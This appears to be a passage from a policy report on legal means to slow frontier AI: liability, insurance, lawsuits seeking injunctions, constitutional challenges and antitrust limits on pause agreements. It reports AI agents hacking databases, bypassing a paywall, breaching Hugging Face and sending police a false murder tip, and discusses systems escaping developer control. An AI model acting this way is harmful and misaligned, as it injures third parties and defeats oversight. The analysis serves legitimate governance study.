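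Ramakrishnan also warns that liability gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, because every worrying test result could become evidence against them. In the Hugging Face case, the timeline that makes OpenAI look careless comes largely from OpenAI's own disclosures, and another company's lawyers might advise it to write less down. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate and that government or neutral experts must also check developers' safety work in advance.

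Liability does little about near misses, either. In October 2026 Anthropic revealed that one of its agents had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Kahn reports that the police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The failure was alarming, but probably nobody suffered a loss they could sue over.

### When the company cannot pay

The example also assumed that the company could pay $1 trillion. Suppose instead that it is worth $100 billion. The disaster would bankrupt it, and the victims would recover a tenth of their losses. The company's expected cost is then 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million, a tenth of the expected harm. The safety work would reduce this to $30 million. Waiting would therefore save the company $70 million but cost it $400 million, so it would release the model without waiting.

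Smaller companies have even less to lose. Aldmoor, worth $300 million, would face an expected cost of $300,000 a year for the same risk. If a disaster killed enough people or destroyed the courts, nobody would collect damages.

**Compulsory insurance** is the most familiar remedy. A law could forbid companies to train or release a frontier model without, say, $50 billion of cover. An insurer might inspect the company's security and charge less if it was good. But the cover and the company's own $100 billion would together provide only $150 billion, or 15% of the damage. The insurer would also have no past claims to learn from. If one insurer estimated the chance of disaster at 0.1% and another at 0.001%, the first would calculate a fair premium of $50 million and the second $500,000. An insurer that cannot tell careful developers from careless ones may charge them all the same, which weakens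 their incentive to be careful. Tsalidis argues that a single failure could exceed what any insurer can absorb. If no insurer would sell the policy, the requirement would become a ban imposed in effect by insurers rather than legislators.

**Punitive damages** could reach risks that nobody can insure. Weil has proposed using them in this way in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Courts normally award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil would have them use a smaller accident, one that the company can pay for, to charge it for the risk of a much larger one. The award can follow a simple formula:

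punitive damages = uncovered expected harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident

In the example, the uncovered expected harm is $900 million a year. If the model has a 5% chance each year of causing a smaller accident of the same kind, the award for that accident should be $18 billion. The company's expected payment is then 0.05 × $18 billion, or $900 million a year, which equals the uncovered harm, and the company can afford the award.

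At a 0.5% chance of a smaller accident, though, the award would have to be $180 billion, more than the company is worth. The method fails completely if a model behaves well until it can do enormous damage. Juries would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the ordinary damages would satisfy the Constitution. If the smaller accident did $50 million of damage, an $18 billion award would be 360 times that amount. A company facing such an award would also try hard to conceal small accidents, which are the ones regulators most need to hear about.

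**A shared pool** exists for nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each US reactor operator buys private insurance. If an accident costs more than that insurance covers, every operator contributes up to a fixed amount per reactor. The two layers together come to roughly $16 billion, and the operators' liability is capped at that total. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the operators set up an institute that inspects their plants, since one company's accident can cost all of them money.

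An AI pool would have far fewer members. If five companies each promised $60 billion, they would raise $300 billion, less than a third of the damage in the example. They might not have the money when they needed it, because an AI disaster would probably crash every AI company's shares. A pool also spreads the cost of one member's recklessness over the others, and a cap leaves the public to pay for any damage above it. Mutual inspection could be valuable during a pause, but competitors would be reluctant to show each other their research.

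**Personal liability** would apply to directors and executives. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, the economist Dean Baker (2026) argues that they should face serious financial risk and possibly prison. He does not trust the current federal government to regulate AI, so he favors state prosecutions and civil suits. One of his examples is an AI system that hacks a city's traffic controls and causes fatal crashes.

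Directors cannot pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, so the purpose of making them personally liable is to deter them from taking risks. Financial liability alone might not be enough. A director with $50 million and a 0.1% chance each year of losing it all has an expected loss of $50,000 a year, and companies usually insure their directors and promise to cover their legal costs. The law would have to forbid that for serious violations. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but a prosecutor must generally prove what a particular person knew or ignored, so directors might respond by avoiding bad news. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board was, and their ignorance would have protected them under a rule that punished only knowledge. A statute could instead make a named executive responsible for the security of tests, although some careful people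 would then refuse the job.

### Bills and directives

Two US bills would write product liability for AI into federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937) in 2025. Senator Marsha Blackburn's much longer bill contains a title with similar provisions, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. The EU withdrew one liability directive in 2025 but kept another, which is due to apply from December 9, 2026.

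| Law | Status | Must the claimant prove carelessness? | Would it have helped Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Not passed | Not if the product was dangerously defective | Doubtful, since OpenAI had not sold the model |
| Blackburn's bill, Title VII | Not formally introduced as of January 2026 | Probably not for a dangerously defective product | Doubtful, for the same reason |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposed 2022, withdrawn 2025 | Yes, but with help from the court | Possibly, depending on national law |
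| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Due to apply from December 9, 2026 | No, but the product must be defective | No, since only individuals can claim |

The AI LEAD Act would let claimants sue a developer that designed its system carelessly, gave inadequate warnings, broke an express promise about the system, or distributed it in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. Liability on the last ground would be strict and would cover foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Claimants would not need a contract with the developer, and they could recover financial losses. A developer could not use its terms of service to escape liability.

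Two provisions would strengthen a pause. Under the first, a system that violates an applicable safety statute counts as defective with respect to the risks the statute addresses. If a pause law qualified as such a statute, a developer that trained a model in breach of it would start any lawsuit at a disadvantage. Under the second, a company that deployed a system can be liable in the developer's place if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Businesses would then have a reason to avoid models from firms like Aldmoor, though they might also avoid those from honest start-ups.

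The bill's findings mention harm to businesses, but its list of who may sue includes only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A company such as Hugging Face might have to persuade an attorney general to act.

Blackburn's bill lets "private actors" sue, but the duty of care it creates is only to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and Hugging Face was not a user. The National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026) warns that smaller developers may lack the money to defend themselves against federal, state and private claims at once. The large companies disagree with each other about liability. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on AI catastrophes, as Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*.

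The withdrawn EU directive would have kept fault as the basis of liability while making it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault caused the system's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens in the European Parliament sought to revive AI liability legislation after the summer's incidents, calling in October 2026 for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act was enough. That act lets regulators fine companies, but the fines do not compensate victims. Stanciuc also reports that Sam Altman has floated a liability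 framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

The revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it was not at fault, but not for purely financial losses (ActuIA, *Agents IA*, 2026). The directive also covers some damage to private property and data, and courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. It applies only to products put on the EU market or into service there after December 9, 2026. If a pause began in 2026, most models already in use would remain under the older rules, which date from 1985.

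### Oversight in exchange for protection

Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes easing liability in return for more supervision. Governments would authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check developers against them. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met the heightened standard would get a safe harbour, so victims could not sue them in tort when a user misused their models. Ball expects competition among several such bodies to produce better methods than a single government regulator would.

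The plan addresses one of Ramakrishnan's worries, because a developer with less to fear from lawsuits can investigate its models more openly. The protection covers only misuse by customers, so Hugging Face could still sue over OpenAI's own test.

The main cost falls on the victims of misuse. If a criminal used a certified model to do $4 billion of damage to hospitals, the hospitals could sue the criminal, who almost certainly couldn't pay. The developer would also lose a reason to improve its safeguards beyond what the certificate required. Weil makes that objection to prescriptive rules in general, and argues that approval systems give companies little incentive to keep investing in safety once approved. Because the private bodies compete, developers may also choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom".

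A legislature could give developers partial protection from liability. The AI LEAD Act lets a court count compliance with safety rules in a developer's favour, but the developer can still lose. A safe harbour could also exclude companies that hid a known danger, or apply only to losses below a set amount, so developers would remain liable for the disasters a pause is meant to prevent.

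## Could a court order a pause, or strike one down?

A court can stop training with an injunction, and managers who defy one risk fines and jail for contempt of court. Damages compensate people for past harm, but a company that can afford them may carry on training. In November 2026 four nonprofits asked a California judge for an injunction against five leading AI developers.

### The San Francisco lawsuit

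Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12. Matthew Platkin, a former New Jersey attorney general, filed the complaint. Another lawyer for the plaintiffs works for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face breach.

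The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement of AI systems
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, which the plaintiffs define as AI that at least matches human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains
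- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which is harm to the health or property of the community at large.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the order the nonprofits want. It would bar each defendant from developing or deploying a system more capable than its best one on the day of filing, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. As of November 13, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no formal response from any defendant.

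Besides the Hugging Face breach, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government health database, and bypassed a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia.

The plaintiffs rely even more on what the companies' leaders have said. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world", Elon Musk's warning of "civilization destruction", and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Courts generally accept a company's own statements as evidence against it, but these three vary in value. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed. Amodei's estimate is about the whole future of AI, so it does not show that Anthropic's next model will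 probably hurt anyone.

Anthropic made a more useful statement in the registration document for its share sale, which it amended two days before the suit. It warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic can hardly dismiss a securities filing as a casual remark, although companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk in one.

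### What the plaintiffs would have to prove

**Standing** is the right to bring a case. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice it challenges. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the dangers. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time countering an insurer's policy, but time spent on the lawsuit itself does not count.

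Irreplaceable Education Fund, which moved resources from other work, seems to have a stronger claim to standing than the Alliance for Secure AI, because warning about AI is the Alliance's ordinary work. One plaintiff with standing would probably be enough.

The nonprofits would have had more trouble in federal court. The US Supreme Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation cannot create standing to sue by spending money to oppose a policy. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by people who feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. The court considered their fear too speculative, whereas the AI plaintiffs can at least cite real break-ins.

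**A broken law** is harder to establish, because plaintiffs who call a practice "unlawful" must identify another law that it violates. Computer crime statutes are the obvious choice for hacking, but the claim may depend on what staff knew, as in the September suit against OpenAI. No statute yet forbids building superintelligence or using AI to improve AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would, but Congress has not passed it.

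The remaining claim is nuisance, which California defines partly as something that injures health or obstructs the free use of property. That is presumably why the plaintiffs allege harm to public health and interference with computer systems. Their best precedent is probably *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a California appeals court held three companies responsible for promoting lead paint decades earlier despite knowing it was dangerous. The executives' warnings could help prove the same kind of knowledge. But lead paint had already poisoned children, whereas the worst harms in this suit are predictions, and judges usually want proof that a threatened nuisance is probable. Courts elsewhere have also resisted extending the doctrine. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it would not apply nuisance law to the sale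 of lawful products.

The plaintiffs can also argue that the practices are "unfair". Many California courts decide this by weighing the harm to victims against the usefulness of the practice and the company's reasons for it. A judge would then have to compare a disputed chance of catastrophe with the value of better medicines and software.

**An order before trial** would require more. When deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction, a California judge considers how likely the plaintiffs are to win and which side would suffer more while waiting for trial. A strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker showing on the other, but only if the plaintiffs have some chance of winning. Even the risk of human extinction would therefore not justify an injunction if the claim had no basis in law. The plaintiffs would normally also have to post a bond to cover the companies' losses if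 the order turned out to be wrong. Those losses could reach billions of dollars, which four nonprofits could not guarantee.

In September, before anyone filed this suit, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that attorneys were sceptical of suing to stop AI before a disaster. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, a commentator's analysis of the 63-page complaint, Hetzscholdt (2026) finds the evidence of safety problems increasingly persuasive but the case for this particular injunction "considerably more difficult". Platkin and the other lawyers for the plaintiffs argue that the harm has begun, because frontier systems "are already autonomously breaking the law". That is a good argument about hacking, but the natural remedy for hacking is an order to isolate and monitor agents, which is much narrower than a ban on better models.

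### How would a judge define and supervise the halt?

People must be able to tell from an injunction what it forbids, because they can be jailed for disobeying it. The phrase "more capable" is not clear enough, since a new model might be better at programming and worse at chemistry. The judge would have to choose a measure of capability or appoint someone to choose one.

A court would also have to decide whether the baseline includes internal models. In November, Anthropic's best internal model was more capable than any it had released. If internal models count, Anthropic could still release something stronger than anything it sells, but if they don't, it might have to stop using a model it already has. Each defendant would also have a different ceiling, so Meta could not catch up with Anthropic, while a developer outside the suit could overtake them both.

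Courts have supervised technology companies closely before. Under a 2002 decree that ended the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of three software experts had access to the company's source code and staff until 2011. A similar committee could inspect an AI developer's training logs. But Microsoft had agreed to the decree, and the decree left it free to improve its products.

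A court-ordered halt could take effect quickly. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to do something but not an order to refrain from something, so the companies would have to stop while they appealed unless a higher court suspended the order. They could later ask the judge to lift the injunction if the facts or the law changed.

### Should legislators decide instead?

The defendants will probably argue that a national halt is a matter for elected politicians. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states and other plaintiffs asked federal judges to cap power companies' carbon emissions as a public nuisance. The US Supreme Court unanimously refused because Congress had given the job to the Environmental Protection Agency, which had scientists and could write rules for the whole industry. California appeals courts have also declined to use the Unfair Competition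 Law to settle complex economic policy questions.

The nonprofits can reply that Congress has not given any agency authority over frontier AI. They argue that no industry has "the right to self-regulate the development of such dangerous products". OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on superintelligence on September 29, but EconoTimes notes that it has no mandatory timeline or sanction. A federal licensing law, which some supporters of a pause want, would weaken the nonprofits' reply and, if it displaced state law, could end the suit.

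### Suits by state governments

A state attorney general avoids the standing problem. The Florida Attorney General can enforce the state's consumer protection law in the public interest without showing a loss of money or property. Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state sought consumer protection orders and also asked the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in Florida a public nuisance.

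On September 28 Uthmeier asked the Highlands County circuit court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". In its reply, OpenAI distinguished supporting regulation for a whole industry from consenting to an order against one company. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also recently announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards. OpenAI could argue that this made an injunction unnecessary, though Florida could answer that a company can end its own pause whenever it likes.

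Florida's request is easier to grant than the nonprofits' because OpenAI could resume work once it had outside oversight. But the request fits awkwardly with a consumer protection suit. A judge who found that OpenAI had misled Floridians about safety would naturally order it to stop misleading them. The state would need to explain why Floridians also need protection from a model OpenAI has not yet built.

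Claims Journal reported that the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. There is no agreed test for that, so the order could amount to an indefinite ban.

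### Does the First Amendment protect code and weights?

If a statute or an agency imposed the pause, the companies would be the ones asking for an injunction. A free-speech claim would be among their most promising arguments, because it could defeat even a clear act of Congress.

Their strongest authority on licensing is *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, needed a licence under export rules to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the source code was speech and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a restriction imposed before the speech is published. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules, so *Bernstein* is not binding precedent. But another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects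 source code.

Model weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. Programmers write and read source code, but nobody writes a model's billions of weights or can read them the way programmers read code. Governments can also regulate what code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function.

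A law of that kind must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court used this test in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) to uphold a law that banned TikTok, an app with about 170 million American users, unless its Chinese owner sold it. Courts could treat a pause similarly if Congress justified it on national security grounds.

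A pause that defines the covered systems by training compute would be safer in court than one that defines them by capability, although compute is a poor measure of danger. A compute limit applies regardless of what a model might say. A ban on models that can persuade people or explain how to make a pathogen depends partly on the content of their answers, so a court might apply a stricter test. A ban on publishing weights is also more open to challenge than a ban on training, because publication communicates something to other people. Brookings argued in 2023 for a right to train on lawfully gathered data, which would protect training as well, but the government could reply that a compute limit leaves everybody free to collect, read and share the data.

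The First Amendment limits court orders too. Florida wants a judge to restrict ChatGPT's use of first-person language, which would regulate the wording of its answers much more directly than a training halt would. OpenAI's free-speech defence is already in dispute in a federal case over a mass shooting, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling there may settle little about training, because the case concerns ChatGPT's alleged help to the gunman.

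### Would the government have to compensate the companies?

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. A regulation can count as a taking even if the owner keeps the property. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the government must normally compensate a landowner when a building ban leaves the land with no economic value. An AI company could make the same argument about a half-finished model that a pause bars it from completing.

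The government has two good replies. In *Lucas* itself, the court warned owners of personal property, which would include chips, that new regulation might make it worthless. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), it held that a 32-month moratorium on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Judges instead weigh the owner's loss, the investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

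Suppose a company owns $10 billion of chips that last five years, and uses half of them for training and half to serve customers. A one-year training halt would waste a fifth of the training chips' useful life, a loss of $1 billion, or 10% of the value of all the chips. The company would lose less if it could switch the idle chips to serving customers. When the Supreme Court set out the factors for deciding whether a regulation requires compensation, in *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), it cited cases in which owners had lost 75% or more of their property's value and received no compensation. A permanent ban would cost far more than a one-year halt. Investors' argument would be stronger if officials had encouraged them to build, and weaker if the company's share documents had warned of a halt.

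The law treats seizing property differently from restricting its use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for raisins it takes from growers, just as it must pay for land. A law that made companies hand over lawfully owned chips would face a similar claim, so a drafter who wants to save money would do better to order companies to leave the chips idle. A successful takings claim usually wins money but leaves the pause in force.

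### How much can Congress leave to an agency?

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to an agency, so it has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The companies' strongest precedent is *Schechter Poultry v. United States* (1935), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president approve codes of "fair competition" that industry groups had written. An AI law that made whatever standards developers wrote for themselves binding would look uncomfortably similar.

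The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal statute for delegating too much legislative power since 1935. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it rejected a challenge to an agency's power to set the charges that fund telephone and internet subsidies. A pause is well protected from such a challenge if Congress itself sets the compute threshold and the starting date. Its licensing rules are more vulnerable if they let the agency decide which risks matter and how safe a model must be. Congress could make them less vulnerable by listing the harms that justify refusing a licence.

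An agency that ordered a pause under an old, general statute would be much more vulnerable in court. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) requires clear permission from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges have also had to interpret unclear statutes themselves instead of deferring to the agency. Congress could avoid both problems by passing a statute that expressly authorises a pause.

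If a company defeated a pause in court, its competitors might not benefit immediately. The Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) that federal judges who block a government policy generally may not extend that protection to people outside the case. One laboratory could then resume training while others waited for their own rulings, which would put pressure on higher courts to decide quickly.

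### What a court can do that an agency cannot

A court can use existing laws, and private groups can ask it to act when the government will not. President Trump has so far encouraged AI companies to police themselves, as Swenson notes, but he cannot remove a California judge. The parties to a lawsuit can also demand internal documents and question executives under oath, which could reveal warnings a company never published. Only a court can jail a manager for contempt, so if a company ignores an agency's order, the agency must eventually go before a judge.

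But a judge hears from the parties to one case and can generally bind only them and those who act with them. An agency can write a single rule for every developer, including companies that do not exist yet. Congress can authorise the agency to inspect data centres without first suing anyone, and the agency can hire its own testers and lower a compute threshold as training methods improve. OpenAI responded to Florida that policies should "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". That position serves OpenAI's own interests, but it is a fair criticism of using injunctions to impose a general pause.

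## Can companies slow down by agreement?

The leading developers could also agree among themselves to slow down, without waiting for Congress or the courts. Dario Amodei's first pacing essay, published on September 12, 2026, proposes such an agreement as part of a larger plan.

### Amodei's three steps

The plan starts with embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation ongoing access much like an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei considers this the key to any agreement on speed, because competitors need a way to know that a company has slowed down.

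Frontier companies in democratic countries would also adopt common safety standards and limit the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei admits that some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek an understanding with China and other authoritarian governments, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

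Only the commitment to evaluators binds Anthropic now, and it is voluntary. Anthropic made it without waiting for competitors and asked governments to impose the same duty on them. The limits on speed depend on other companies and on governments. In the November sequel, Amodei outlined legislation that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to stop them from reaching full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them.

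Other chief executives quickly supported the September essay. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably within five days. *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) also lists Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Their support did not settle how much slower development should be, when the slowdown should start, or what should happen to a company that sped up again. OpenAI's proposal in late November did not settle these questions either.

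On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including checks by outside evaluators and independent oversight by the board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Mascellino (2026) describes it as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord commits more companies to a loose version of Amodei's evaluators, but Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and self-police. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

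### Why slowing down alone doesn't pay

Suppose two equal companies share a market that yields $20 billion a year in profit. If they move at the same speed, each earns $10 billion. If one slows down and the other continues, the faster company earns $16 billion and the slower one $4 billion. But each company that continues adds $4 billion a year to the expected losses of both, because a disaster at one would frighten customers and investors away from the other. The table shows each company's profit after expected losses, in billions of dollars a year.

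| | B slows down | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A 10, B 10 | A 0, B 12 |
| **A continues** | A 12, B 0 | A 2, B 2 |

Each company earns $10 billion if both slow down and $2 billion if both continue. But A earns $2 billion more by continuing, whatever B does. If B slows down, A earns $12 billion instead of $10 billion, and if B continues, A earns $2 billion instead of nothing. B has the same incentive, so both continue. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

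A penalty would deter cheating if the expected penalty were more than $2 billion. With a fine of $5 billion, the chance of getting caught would have to be more than 40%. The threat of retaliation could also deter cheating. A company that cheats gains $2 billion a year until its competitor finds out and speeds up too. From then on, the cheater earns $8 billion a year less than it would have by cooperating. If evaluators noticed within three months, the company would lose money overall by cheating. But the threat wouldn't deter a company that could gain a permanent lead in three months, which recursive self-improvement might make possible.

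A slowdown that applied equally to every company would tend to preserve the current ranking, so a company in fourth place has less reason to sign than the leader. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning, and Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage.

A letter from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, describes "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

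### What companies promised before

Some companies had already promised to stop unilaterally if the risks became too high. In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. That December, OpenAI published a framework under which it would not develop a model further if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, promised to set limits on risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it within those limits.

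OpenAI and Anthropic later made their promises depend on what competitors did. In October 2024, Anthropic added a footnote allowing it to lower its requirements if another developer went ahead without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that if careful developers paused, the least careful ones would set the pace.

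That June, Anthropic instead said it would "expect" to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but its statement specified none of these.

The payoffs in the table could account for the revisions even if the companies acted in good faith. In the example, a promise to stop regardless of competitors costs the company $2 billion a year, while a conditional promise costs nothing until others join. But competitors cannot rely much on a promise that a company may rewrite once keeping it becomes expensive. California's SB 53 only partly solves this problem. Large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish or risk fines of up to $1 million per violation, but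 they may change a framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

### When would an agreement break antitrust law?

A contract between the companies would be harder to rewrite, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds, including price-fixing and agreements to limit output, are illegal per se, which means courts will not consider any justification for them.

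An agreement to pause is, in form, an agreement among competitors not to develop and release products. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, therefore thinks a court might treat it as a limit on output. A written commitment, a duty to notify the others, inspections and penalties would help make the pause work, but they would also make an antitrust case easier to prove because they are good evidence that an agreement exists.

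Even under the rule of reason, safety might not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks to people who are not customers. But a company that wrongly counted on leniency could owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general could sue even if the federal government chose not to.

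A fairly close precedent dates from 1969, when the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. The companies settled by accepting a court order. They had allegedly agreed to slow down a technology that would have made their products safer for the public, whereas AI developers would be slowing down one they consider dangerous. Still, the case shows why courts distrust agreements between competitors to innovate less.

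The legal risk of a pause depends heavily on how it is organised. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The table lists the four versions of the scheme and Felstead's view of the legal risk of each.

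| Who decides on the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The developers, by a joint agreement | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| One auditor, under separate contracts with each developer | In between, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The legislature, by requiring tests and pauses | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

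Safety standards are much less risky. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem blog, 2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp notes that about 600 private organisations set standards in the United States. Courts now judge their work under the rule of reason and usually approve it. In the *Eliason* case, a court upheld private standards for commercial refrigerators. To win, a manufacturer whose design had failed would have had to show discrimination, or conduct that was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable". Members may also agree not to use a product the organisation has found unsafe, and insurers may refuse to cover it.

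Courts intervene when competitors misuse standard-setting. Makers of steel electrical conduit once brought allies into a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit, whatever its merits. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a plastic conduit manufacturer's antitrust claim against them.

AI companies could probably agree not to release any agent until it had passed a test of whether it could escape its sandbox. A difficult test would slow them all down. A rule that each company may train only one new generation of models a year looks much more like a limit on output. Hovenkamp doubts that a bare agreement to restrain innovation would work, because profit-seeking competitors would choose the most profitable pace, which may not be the safest. He adds that a powerful enough threat might change the courts' attitude.

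### Does a slowdown need an exemption?

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so they can coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Congress would have to declare that the Sherman Act does not apply to certain agreements. The companies could then sign a contract that provides for inspections and fines and ask a court to enforce it, which a court would not do if the contract were illegal. If Congress also displaced state antitrust law, state attorneys general could not use that law to challenge the deal. But an exemption would only permit a slowdown, so a company that refused to sign could carry on as before.

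Companies may already share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law, and an article in Lawfare suggests using that rule as a model for AI safety. In July 2026 Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a bill that would let AI developers share information about threats, as Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*. Sharing this information would not slow development, so companies would need a broader exemption to agree to a pause.

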